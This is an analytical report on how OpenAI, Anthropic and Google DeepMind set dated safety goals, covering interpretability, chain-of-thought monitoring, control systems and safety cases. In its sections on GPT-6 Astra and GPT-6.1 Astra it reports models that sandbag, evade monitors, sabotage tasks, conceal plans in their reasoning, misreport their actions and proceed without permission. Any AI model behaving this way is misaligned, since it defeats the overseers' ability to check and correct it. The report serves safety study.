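The Mission Alignment team was less of a successor to the Superalignment team than its name suggests. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved them elsewhere. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Disbanding the team may have weakened the mission's standing inside the company, but it probably did little harm to technical alignment research.

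In 2026, OpenAI also moved responsibility for safety to its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and security to Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Chen also oversees the work that makes models more capable. This could help safety researchers get early access to new models, and OpenAI has argued for integrating the two kinds of work. But the person who decides between them now has reasons to favour capabilities, the same problem that the Superalignment team's requests ran into.

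OpenAI now relies more on reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the non-profit's board oversees them. VentureBeat lists Altman among the committee's original leaders in 2024. Reviewers can hold back a dangerous model, which the Superalignment team had no stated power to do, but they depend on others to do the research that would make the model safe.

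### What the trial added

Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. The safety teams came up as evidence, and Campbell said the mission would be difficult to achieve without the kind of work they did. OpenAI's side reasonably replied that the mission itself takes enormous amounts of compute, and therefore money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that only a for-profit structure could raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI.

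Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial products need a lot of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike and Sutskever would presumably have disagreed, because their plan depended on computing power. Their complaint would have been about who got to use it.

Achiam's testimony was about an earlier dispute over timelines. According to The American Bazaar (2026), he described a staff meeting in February 2018, when Musk was about to compete with OpenAI for engineers. Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively because another company might get there first and misuse it. Achiam objected to the rushed timeline, and Musk called him a "jackass", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Two months after the meeting, OpenAI warned in its Charter about a race without time for safety precautions. Musk had a similar fear but had concluded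 that OpenAI should go faster.

The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal. Musk's case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept the compute pledge. As reported, Campbell gave no figure for the compute the Superalignment team received.

### The deadline in December 2026

OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. With seven months left, it has published nothing to suggest that it is close to solving them.

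In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. An essay OpenAI published the same month says the company will keep seeking technical solutions to alignment. The essay's author fears that nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. In its November post, OpenAI said it isolates models during training because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

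That last remark is about unfinished models, and OpenAI says it relies more on alignment after training, so it would be unfair to read the remark as an admission that the released models are misaligned. But the 2023 goal was to align systems much smarter than people, with evidence that would convince the wider research community. OpenAI can hardly claim to have that evidence while it still needs to cut its training systems off from the internet in case alignment fails.

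Leike expected most of the progress to come in the final year, so even a plan on schedule might have looked unfinished with this little time left. But he also expected the automated researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI has since set newer dates for automating research, but it hasn't said that it reached Leike's alignment milestones. The Metaculus forecasters who saw almost no chance of a declared solution in time were probably about right.

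OpenAI doesn't seem to have withdrawn the goal. The 2023 announcement is still on its website, with the four-year target in the opening lines, but the company's recent safety statements describe alignment as ongoing work with no completion date. Dropping the date would be defensible if OpenAI explained why, since the deadline was a guess about how long the work would take.

Leike was speaking for a team that no longer exists when he promised to tell the public about a failure, and OpenAI has not publicly given that job to anyone else.

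## Dated forecasts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both forecast when advanced AI might arrive. Anthropic thought powerful AI might come in 2026 or 2027 and set itself a research goal for 2027. Google DeepMind considered very capable AI plausible by 2030 and concluded that it needed safeguards it could put in place at short notice.

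### From "the coming decade" to 2026 or 2027

In 2023 Anthropic said only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was better than 10%. Nineteen months later, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though he also saw ways it could take much longer. His argument depended little on the date, because he assumed such AI would arrive reasonably soon and wrote about what it might do for health, poverty and peace in its first five to ten years.

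By January 2025, Amodei was calling 2026 or 2027 the most likely dates. In March, Anthropic (2025) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic was firmer when it announced the submission on its website, where it said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It credited the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, although Amodei had written nothing that definite there.

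"Expect" is a much stronger claim than "could". The submission does contain one flat prediction, but with a later date. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

Anthropic also changed what it was forecasting. The essay and the submission define powerful AI in similar words, but the submission asks for less.

| | Essay, October 2024 | Submission, March 2025 |
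|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines |
| Work on a computer | Uses everything a remote worker can use, with more skill than the most capable humans | Uses the same tools, with no stated level of skill |
| Long tasks | Works alone for hours, days or weeks | The same |
| Physical world | Controls robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Much the same |
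| Scale | Millions of copies, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Not part of the definition |

Anthropic kept the phrase "country of geniuses" in the submission, but only as an illustration. A single Nobel-level system that ran slowly and at great expense would meet the submission's definition but not the essay's, which requires many copies. Amodei expected computing clusters to be big enough to run millions of copies by about 2027, so 2026 was early by his own definition, even if a system was intelligent enough by then.

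In January 2026, Amodei repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. According to Fortune (2026), he warned that it might be the most serious national security threat in a century. The early end of his range was now January 2027, about a year later than it had been fifteen months before.

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic used the forecast mostly to ask the government to act. It wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for security risks. It also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for AI by 2027, when it expected training one frontier model to take about five gigawatts. As in *Core views*, Anthropic used one forecast to argue for making development both safer, in this case through testing, and faster, through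 more power.

### A research goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei used these dates to set a deadline for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He wrote that AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems".

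Of the goals with deadlines discussed so far, this one follows most directly from a forecast. OpenAI's four-year deadline, by contrast, was a compromise between urgency and what the team thought it could achieve.

Amodei wants to look inside models because a deceptive model would behave well during testing. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but you wouldn't want to depend on it.

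The internal workings of a language model are hard to read because nobody designed them. The model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training. Researchers had found single artificial neurons in image models that stood for single concepts, such as a car. But most neurons in language models mix many unrelated concepts, which lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons. Anthropic and others then used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons, which they call features, that each correspond to one concept.

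Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. It later began to trace circuits, groups of features that carry out steps of reasoning. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with the one for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin".

These are real advances, but Anthropic had mapped only a small part of the model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million concepts would be about 3% at most. Researchers had traced a few circuits by hand, and he expects there are millions.

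### What the test would have to do

Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for the most advanced models. It would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick the model into breaking its rules. The 2027 goal is looser because it covers only "most" problems.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden flaw. It has a scan that finds such a flaw with probability *d* and, to keep things simple, never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is

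$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}.$$

A scan that finds 60% of flaws does find "most" of them, and a clean result from it reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4.3%. A clean result from a scan that finds 95% reduces it to about 0.6%. The weaker scan would still be useful, but few people would want to release a "country of geniuses" based on its results.

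Researchers need models with known flaws to measure *d*. Amodei describes an experiment in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

That is encouraging, but a flaw that people plant may be easier to find than one that develops on its own during training. Amodei also wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, so researchers had no natural example of the flaws that worry him most and couldn't measure how often a scan would catch them.

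The scan also has to stay independent of training. Amodei compares it to a test set, the questions developers hold back to check what a model has learned. If developers train a model to look clean on the scan, the training may hide the flaw instead of removing it. Even if they only use the scan to decide what to change in training, information about the test gradually leaks into the model. To keep the scan trustworthy, a company has to use it sparingly, which takes some restraint when it is rushing to fix a model before release.

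### Whether 2027 is soon enough

Amodei's dates don't fit together well. He would "bet strongly" on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Either the 2027 goal is well short of that full scan, or Anthropic was aiming for something its chief executive thought unlikely. If powerful AI arrives in 2026, a tool ready at the end of 2027 is also too late for the first such systems.

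His main proposal for gaining time was export controls on chips. He thought these could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before going further. Even two years would not quite be enough for the full scan. If powerful AI was due at the end of 2027 and everyone waited that long, it would be the end of 2029, a few months before the earliest date in his bet. He also compared slowing companies down to stopping a freight train with your toe, and doubted that they would wait.

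Amodei replies that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find problems. OpenAI's monitoring system of August 2026 gives him some support, since it relies partly on detectors that read a model's internal activity. But such detectors presumably look for patterns their builders already know about, and a brain scan would also have to find problems nobody had thought to look for.

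Google DeepMind was less optimistic than Amodei in the same month. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* called interpretability "still quite nascent" and said it could not yet expose a misaligned model that passes its tests, or confirm that a model's explanation of an answer matches its actual reasoning. The field has had twenty months to advance since then, and Amodei could point to rapid progress in the year before. But models have also become more capable, which OpenAI warned in September 2026 can make them harder to monitor.

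None of this evidence shows that Anthropic has reached its goal. To show that, Anthropic would need to measure how often its tools find problems in current frontier models, including problems that the people doing the scan had no hint of. Identifying more features and tracing longer circuits wouldn't be enough. Amodei set no pass mark and named nobody to judge the result. He also didn't say whether "by 2027" means the beginning of the year, which is now weeks away, or the end.

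### DeepMind's first deadline

Google DeepMind had set a more modest deadline a year earlier. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set out commitments that are triggered when a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", at which it could help cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches one such level if it could triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory.

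Dragan and colleagues wrote that the risks were "beyond the reach of present-day models" and aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. In the framework itself, Google DeepMind (2024) expected this to be "well before these risks materialize". The deadline therefore depended on a forecast that the risks would come well after early 2025, but the forecast gave no date for them.

DeepMind tied its testing mainly to progress in AI, aiming to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. If automated researchers increased it by five orders of magnitude in a year, a sixfold increase would take about eight weeks, and the tests would become more frequent without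 anyone revising a timeline.

Under the framework, if a model reaches a warning threshold before the safeguards are ready, DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model didn't reach a critical level unprotected. The second option lets the company continue, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the extra protocols were good enough.

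By its own account, DeepMind met the deadline. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) reported that the company had implemented the framework in its "safety and governance processes" for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. This claim rests on the company's word alone and concerns how it evaluates models. It doesn't show that DeepMind had prepared the safeguards for each critical level, or how the company would behave if it had to hold back a product.

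DeepMind had not started unreasonably early, either. A month later, Anthropic told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed concerning improvements in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. This suggests at least one of the risks was getting closer, though it isn't evidence about Google's models.

Google DeepMind replaced the first version of the framework on the day it reported having implemented that version, and has revised the framework twice since. The dates in the table come from the company's own list.

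| Version | Date | Main features or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical levels in four areas, mostly concerned with misuse |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security for each level, a written safety case before general release, and first steps against models that deceive their developers |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A critical level for harmful manipulation, and safety cases for large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research |
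| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels that require a response earlier, and stricter security against insiders |

The change for internal deployments is important for a company that takes recursive self-improvement seriously, because a safety review that waits for the public release would come too late. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model that speeds up AI research can pose a risk while only the company's own staff are using it.

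Google DeepMind also made its commitment more conditional in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. DeepMind reasons that one company's security is worth much less if its competitors are careless, because a criminal can use the least protected model. That is a fair point about the benefit to society, but a company under pressure could also cite a careless rival as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

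*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on a blog by staff of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier thresholds but criticises the lack of external accountability. Google may involve outside parties "as needed", and the framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment. Other companies have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, concludes that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

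### Ready for any date

DeepMind's April 2025 forecast is about "Exceptional AGI", a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This standard is lower than Anthropic's, which uses Nobel Prize winners as the comparison, and DeepMind considered it only plausible that such a system would exist by 2030.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind based this on how much forecasts vary. For example, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 as the year machines would outperform people at every task. The forecast was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. DeepMind also cites an analysis of 95 old AI predictions that found experts' predictions indistinguishable from non-experts'. This poor record is a problem for a company that plans around a particular year, but it supports DeepMind's case, which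 assumes only that nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

The "anytime" approach follows from that uncertainty, and it favours mitigations that a developer can quickly add to its existing process for building models. One is a form of debate between AI systems, which Anthropic had discussed in 2023. Others involve treating the model like an untrustworthy employee. The company limits the model's access and has a monitor that uses little compute watch it, with a more capable monitor examining suspicious cases.

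Developers can use rough versions of such methods now and improve them as models change. But DeepMind called the whole approach a research agenda with many open problems, so the company was not yet as ready as it aimed to be.

The choice leaves out methods that might be safer but would take years to develop. DeepMind's examples include using formal mathematics to establish guarantees about AI systems, and more basic research into how deep learning works. Uncertainty about timelines isn't enough to rule these out. Suppose, for illustration, that a quick method is ready in one year and removes 40% of the risk, while a slow one takes ten years and removes 80%. If AGI has a 95% chance of taking more than a year, the quick method removes 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of the risk on average. The slow method does better if the chance that AGI takes more than ten years is above

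$$\frac{0.38}{0.8} = 47.5\%.$$

In 2025, a forecaster whose median forecast was 2040, like one of those DeepMind cites, would have put that chance above 50% and preferred the slow method.

DeepMind can reply that a company needs methods it can use if AGI comes early, and that using them doesn't rule out slower research, which DeepMind also recommends investing in. The danger is that every leading company will rely mainly on the quick methods and leave the slow ones to others.

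DeepMind also left for future work the novel risks of superintelligence, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had taken on. It assumed that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps while compute and research effort grow gradually. If so, a developer can test its safeguards at each step and prepare for the next few.

This doesn't guarantee much time between steps, because DeepMind considers recursive self-improvement plausible and warns that it could leave very little time to react. DeepMind proposes having AI do more of the safety research. This is close to OpenAI's 2023 plan, although DeepMind sees automation as a way to speed up the research rather than as its primary aim.

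### A target date or constant readiness

A target date is useful mainly because everyone can see when a company misses it. If Anthropic can't reliably detect most model problems by the end of 2027, it will have missed its goal on any reading. DeepMind's anytime approach has no such date. DeepMind could make its readiness easier to check by holding a drill in which it assumes its next model will be an Exceptional AGI, puts in place whatever safeguards it can within a month, and lets outsiders attack them.

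Anthropic's target date is more vulnerable to a bad forecast than DeepMind's conclusion is. If powerful AI comes a year early, Anthropic's scan may be unfinished, and if the expected date moves to 2035, Anthropic has little reason left to finish in 2027. DeepMind's conclusion holds as long as early arrival remains plausible, so few likely revisions to the forecast would overturn it.

DeepMind's framework shows that a company can combine the two by setting a date to be ready. But its task was much easier than Anthropic's, because it only had to put its own procedures into operation, and it had about eight months to do so. Anthropic had up to 32 months but needed scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule.

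The companies also differed on what should happen if they weren't ready. DeepMind committed to pausing or adding protocols. Amodei wrote that he was very concerned about deploying such systems without better interpretability, but he didn't promise to wait for it. Anthropic set out its conditions for going ahead in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he thought interpretability tests would probably become a key part of checking its most capable models under that policy.

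## OpenAI's dates for automated research and the safety promises made with them

In October 2025, Altman announced on a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He appeared with Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

In OpenAI's video of the event, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki said it was possible that superintelligence, meaning systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes", was less than a decade away. OpenAI had said "this decade" in July 2023, so the outer limit had moved from about 2030 to 2035. Altman soon went further, predicting in a post for OpenAI's tenth anniversary that the company would likely build superintelligence within ten years, as The Decoder reported.

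### Goals and forecasts

OpenAI presented the two research dates as internal goals, though a columnist at The Information called them a "very specific prediction". The difference matters because a company can sensibly set a goal it has only a 40% chance of meeting. Neither Altman nor Pachocki gave a probability for the dates. Altman called them plausible and said OpenAI had missed goals "miserably" before, and Pachocki warned that they might be quite wrong.

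OpenAI can also partly control whether it reaches a goal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that Altman planned to run the automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Even 200,000 chips as powerful as an H100 would have been about 11% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

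The first goal mostly required an existing trend to continue. Pachocki measured progress by how long a task would take a person, and said that models at the time could do tasks of about five hours. OpenAI later defined the intern as able to do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. If that means three eight-hour days, the task length had to grow from about five hours to 24 in ten or eleven months, doubling roughly every four to five months.

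OpenAI also wrote in November that in a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take over an hour. If task length grew from five seconds to an hour in four years, for example, it doubled about every five months.

### The safety strategy presented with the dates

Pachocki divided OpenAI's safety work into five layers, starting inside the model and working outwards:

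- Value alignment is about what the AI fundamentally cares about, including what it does when its instructions conflict.
- Goal alignment is about how it follows instructions and deals with people.
- Reliability means doing easy tasks dependably and expressing uncertainty about hard ones.
- Adversarial robustness means withstanding deliberate attacks by people or other AI systems.
- Systemic safety consists of protections that work even if the AI is misaligned, such as limits on the data and devices it can use.

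He considered value alignment the most important long-term question for superintelligence. Once systems work for long periods on problems at or beyond the limits of human ability, nobody can write complete instructions for them, so developers have to rely on the systems' values. He said the problem was definitely not solved.

His most specific promise was that OpenAI would keep parts of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, "free from supervision" during training. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. A model that isn't trained to have "good thoughts" is less likely to learn to hide bad ones, so its developers can look for problems by reading its reasoning.

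ChatGPT, however, shows users only a summary of that reasoning, because Pachocki thought that if the full text became part of the product, OpenAI would find it hard to avoid training the reasoning to look good. He called the method promising but "somewhat fragile", since it depends on the developer's restraint. OpenAI had also begun discussing industry norms with other companies and studying the method with researchers from Google and Anthropic.

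A week later, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that systems would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

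This is a sensible condition, but OpenAI didn't say how anyone would show that they had met it. It also covers deployment rather than training, so a company could train a superintelligence and study it internally without clearly violating the principle. OpenAI said the whole field might slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, but did not promise that it would do so itself.

| Statement in October or November 2025 | Amount | Date | Test |
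|---|---|---|---|
| Build an AI research intern | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | September 2026 | It meaningfully speeds up researchers |
| Build an automated AI researcher | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | March 2028 | It completes larger research projects on its own |
| Invest in research across the five safety layers | None | None | None |
| Keep part of the chain of thought free from supervision | None | None | None |
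| No deployment of superintelligence without alignment and control | None | None | None |

The non-profit's $25 billion commitment also dates from this livestream. Part of it was for "AI resilience", which is a different problem from aligning a superintelligence. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, explained resilience as society's ability to cope with AI's harms, for example by responding quickly to a man-made pandemic.

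### The intern claim

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) took this gap to mean that only a few people were comfortable running many agents at once.

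These figures show that researchers find the agents worth using, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had grown too. By Leike's reasoning in 2023, if people still have to do half the work, automating the rest can at most double their output, however many agents are running. OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't grow as fast as usage.

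More direct evidence comes from an AI classifier that judged whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A task of a few days is several times longer, and OpenAI said agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

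The claim is still reasonable on OpenAI's definition, because interns need supervision too. The 2028 goal is much harder, since that system is meant to complete large projects on its own. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote in 2026, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI nevertheless reported "strong progress" towards the March 2028 goal. The company set and defined the goal and measured the result itself, so outsiders mostly have to trust its account.

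OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, as the Superalignment team had planned. Its usage figures cover the whole research organisation, so they don't show how much of the new capacity went to alignment. The company also admitted that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems. It promised to slow or stop work on systems it couldn't adequately safeguard. This is a trigger commitment, but OpenAI decides when the condition applies.

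### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Three days before the intern announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical documentation, which describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid secret reasoning inside ordinary text.

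The company stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors. It judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The drop is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of better alignment when the model is also better at avoiding detection.

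OpenAI doesn't seem to have abandoned its promise about the chain of thought. Later that month it recommended that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But Pachocki's promise was about how OpenAI trains its models, so the company could keep it even if their reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI still calls monitorable reasoning a core goal, but now says it also needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

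The design of future models may make this more urgent. A separate Fortune article (2026) reported that experts were alarmed that Astra uses a "looped Transformer", which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so it can do more thinking without writing it down. They worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might do so even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

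### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter process in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, of the kind that other safety-critical industries use.

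Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work. The training team writes a case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically.

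The separate vetoes are valuable if the reviewers notice different problems. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of approving a dangerous run and judge independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.5³ = 12.5%. If they rely on the same evidence and always agree, it remains 50%. The dissenting report should make their judgments more independent, but everyone involved works for OpenAI. Bu reports that auditors should also get enough access to check the case, and that OpenAI wants developers to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

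OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models gain unexpected abilities as they become more capable. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

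By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, it had also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider with access could easily test the 35-second limit, but would have to use judgment to decide whether a safety case is convincing.

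Some evidence suggests that poor test results can affect a release. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to proceed without permission. Altman described holding it back as a normal product decision.

### A limit on superintelligence

In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on how to measure AI progress and how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This goes further than the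 2025 principle, which covered only deployment.

For the thresholds, they suggested using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th word that actually came next, then over *N* words

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}.$$

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.)

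InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying a TechCrunch report, says Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because a model could become much more capable through better reasoning without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI published its scores but calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

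Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which had declined in Astra. If OpenAI set a minimum level of monitorability, its 2025 promise about reasoning could then be tested. The proposal gives no minimum level or date and leaves enforcement undecided. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

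### The case for following capabilities

In 2023 OpenAI gave its safety work a share of compute and a four-year deadline. Its newer safety commitments include no deadline or share of compute, though its plan to automate research has a date. OpenAI explains the lack of a safety deadline or compute share by saying that safeguards should depend on what each model can do.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model could create new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. Like other trigger commitments, the framework does not depend on a forecast date, and it lets OpenAI direct effort to the models that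 need it most. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules that are also based on capability.

OpenAI acted on this principle in August 2026. When early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI required the strictest security for work with the model and moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The safeguards restricted work on the riskier model, as intended, but hardly slowed this kind of research overall.

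A capability-based system also depends on measuring the right capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI listed deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research topics because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracked risks. Astra later showed some ability to do both in adversarial tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since decided to rewrite the framework. Revising it in response to new evidence is sensible, but it means the tests may change.

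The other difficulty is that safeguards take time to develop. If OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, it needs a way to align and monitor that system by the same month, whether or not the system is used for alignment research. OpenAI had 29 months when it announced the goal. By December 2026 it had 15 months left and had published no schedule for the safety techniques.

Altman published a date for building an automated researcher, while admitting that OpenAI "may totally fail", because he thought the public should know what the company was attempting. That is also a good reason to publish a date for the safety techniques. OpenAI could object that its four-year deadline for superintelligence alignment shows the danger of scheduling discoveries, but building an automated researcher may require discoveries too.

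## Anthropic's scaling policy and its dated safety goals, 2023 to 2026

On 19 September 2023, six months after saying it would make commitments that outsiders could check, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It still described the policy that way in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this general promise and introduced a list of dated safety goals.

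### A trigger without a date

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it explained that the 2023 original worked on an "if-then" principle. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If those safeguards weren't ready, it had to pause. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

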